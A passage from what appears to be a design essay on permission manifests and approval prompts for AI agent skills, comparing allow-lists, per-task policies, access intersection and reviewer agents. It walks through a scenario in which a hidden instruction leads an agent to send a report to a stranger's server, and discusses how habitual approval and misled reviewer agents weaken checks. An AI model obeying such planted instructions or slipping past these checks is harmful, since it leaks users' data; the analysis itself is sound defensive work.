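      - 'dashboard.example.com:443'
  secrets:
    use:
      - 'DASHBOARD_TOKEN'
```

The author could instead request general network access, as with SkillGuard's `POST_WEB`, or list the dashboard and have the agent ask about any other destination.

| What the agent tries to do | Any destination | Listed destinations only | Ask about other destinations |
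|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report to the dashboard | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Follow a hidden instruction to send it to a stranger's server | Allowed | Blocked | User decides |
| Send it to the auditor's website, as the user asked | Allowed | Blocked | User decides |
| Upload it to the dashboard with customers' phone numbers attached | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

General network access never blocks the user, but it permits the theft in the second row. The list prevents the theft but also blocks the auditor, whom the author could not have anticipated. An author who receives complaints about blocked uploads might add a wildcard that allows every destination, which would remove the protection.

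Pan and colleagues recommend adding domains or web addresses to SkillGuard's network permissions, and Metere's vocabulary already includes the host. Neither would catch the phone numbers, because the destination is correct. A list of domains also gives little protection if the dashboard belongs to a public file-sharing service, because an attacker could have an account on the same domain.

The system could instead take extra destinations from the user's request, much as Conseca writes a policy for each task. That works if the user types the auditor's address. It is riskier if the user asks the agent to "send it to the address in Priya's email", because an attacker could have written that email. SkillScope's rewritten skills also tie an upload to the user's request, but they rely on the model to follow the condition.

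Whichever rule applies, grith argues that a manifest should only request access, and that the user or organisation should set the upper limit:

access granted = access the skill requests ∩ access the user permits

Programs that the skill starts should be under the same limit, because otherwise a permitted Python script could launch another program to contact the stranger's server. Enforcing this for each skill requires knowing which skill caused an action. grith's own software can't yet trace an action to a particular skill, so it attributes everything to the agent's session.

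### Approval by habit

Asking about other destinations works only if the user reads the question. Metere argues that people who must approve every irreversible action will soon approve without looking. SkillGuard could produce many such prompts, since about three quarters of the permissions that Pan and colleagues rated fell into the "dangerous" or "system" categories. Asking too rarely is also a problem. Nesbitt (2026), in *skills registry threat models*, notes that for skills stored in a code repository, the user usually gets only one prompt, about whether to trust the project folder.

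Metere's main reply is to prompt users less often about verified skills. At the declared level, the dashboard upload would go through without a prompt, but the auditor's website would trigger one. The remaining prompts would each be about something unusual. This depends on a reviewer having judged the skill correctly. The phone numbers would also still reach the dashboard without a prompt.

Metere would also let actions proceed without approval if the system can undo them. That would help with edits to local files but not with uploads, which can't be recalled once someone else has received them. SkillGuard reduces repeated approval requests by letting the user approve an action for the rest of the session, but approving a broad network permission this way also allows later uploads to other sites.

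An organisation can also write fixed rules that decide requests automatically. These rules give consistent answers, but writing them brings back the difficulty of anticipating the auditor.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes another alternative, used in Codex, in which a second agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. This changes the reviewer but not the sandbox's limits. It avoids prompt fatigue, but the second agent could misjudge a request or be misled by the same text that misled the first.

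Pan and colleagues approved all declared requests automatically and argue that real users would stop more attacks by refusing suspicious ones. Users who approve by habit would get about as much protection as Pan and colleagues measured, and users who refuse too many requests would complete fewer tasks. Testing this would require a study long enough for users to form habits, which neither Pan and colleagues nor Metere ran.
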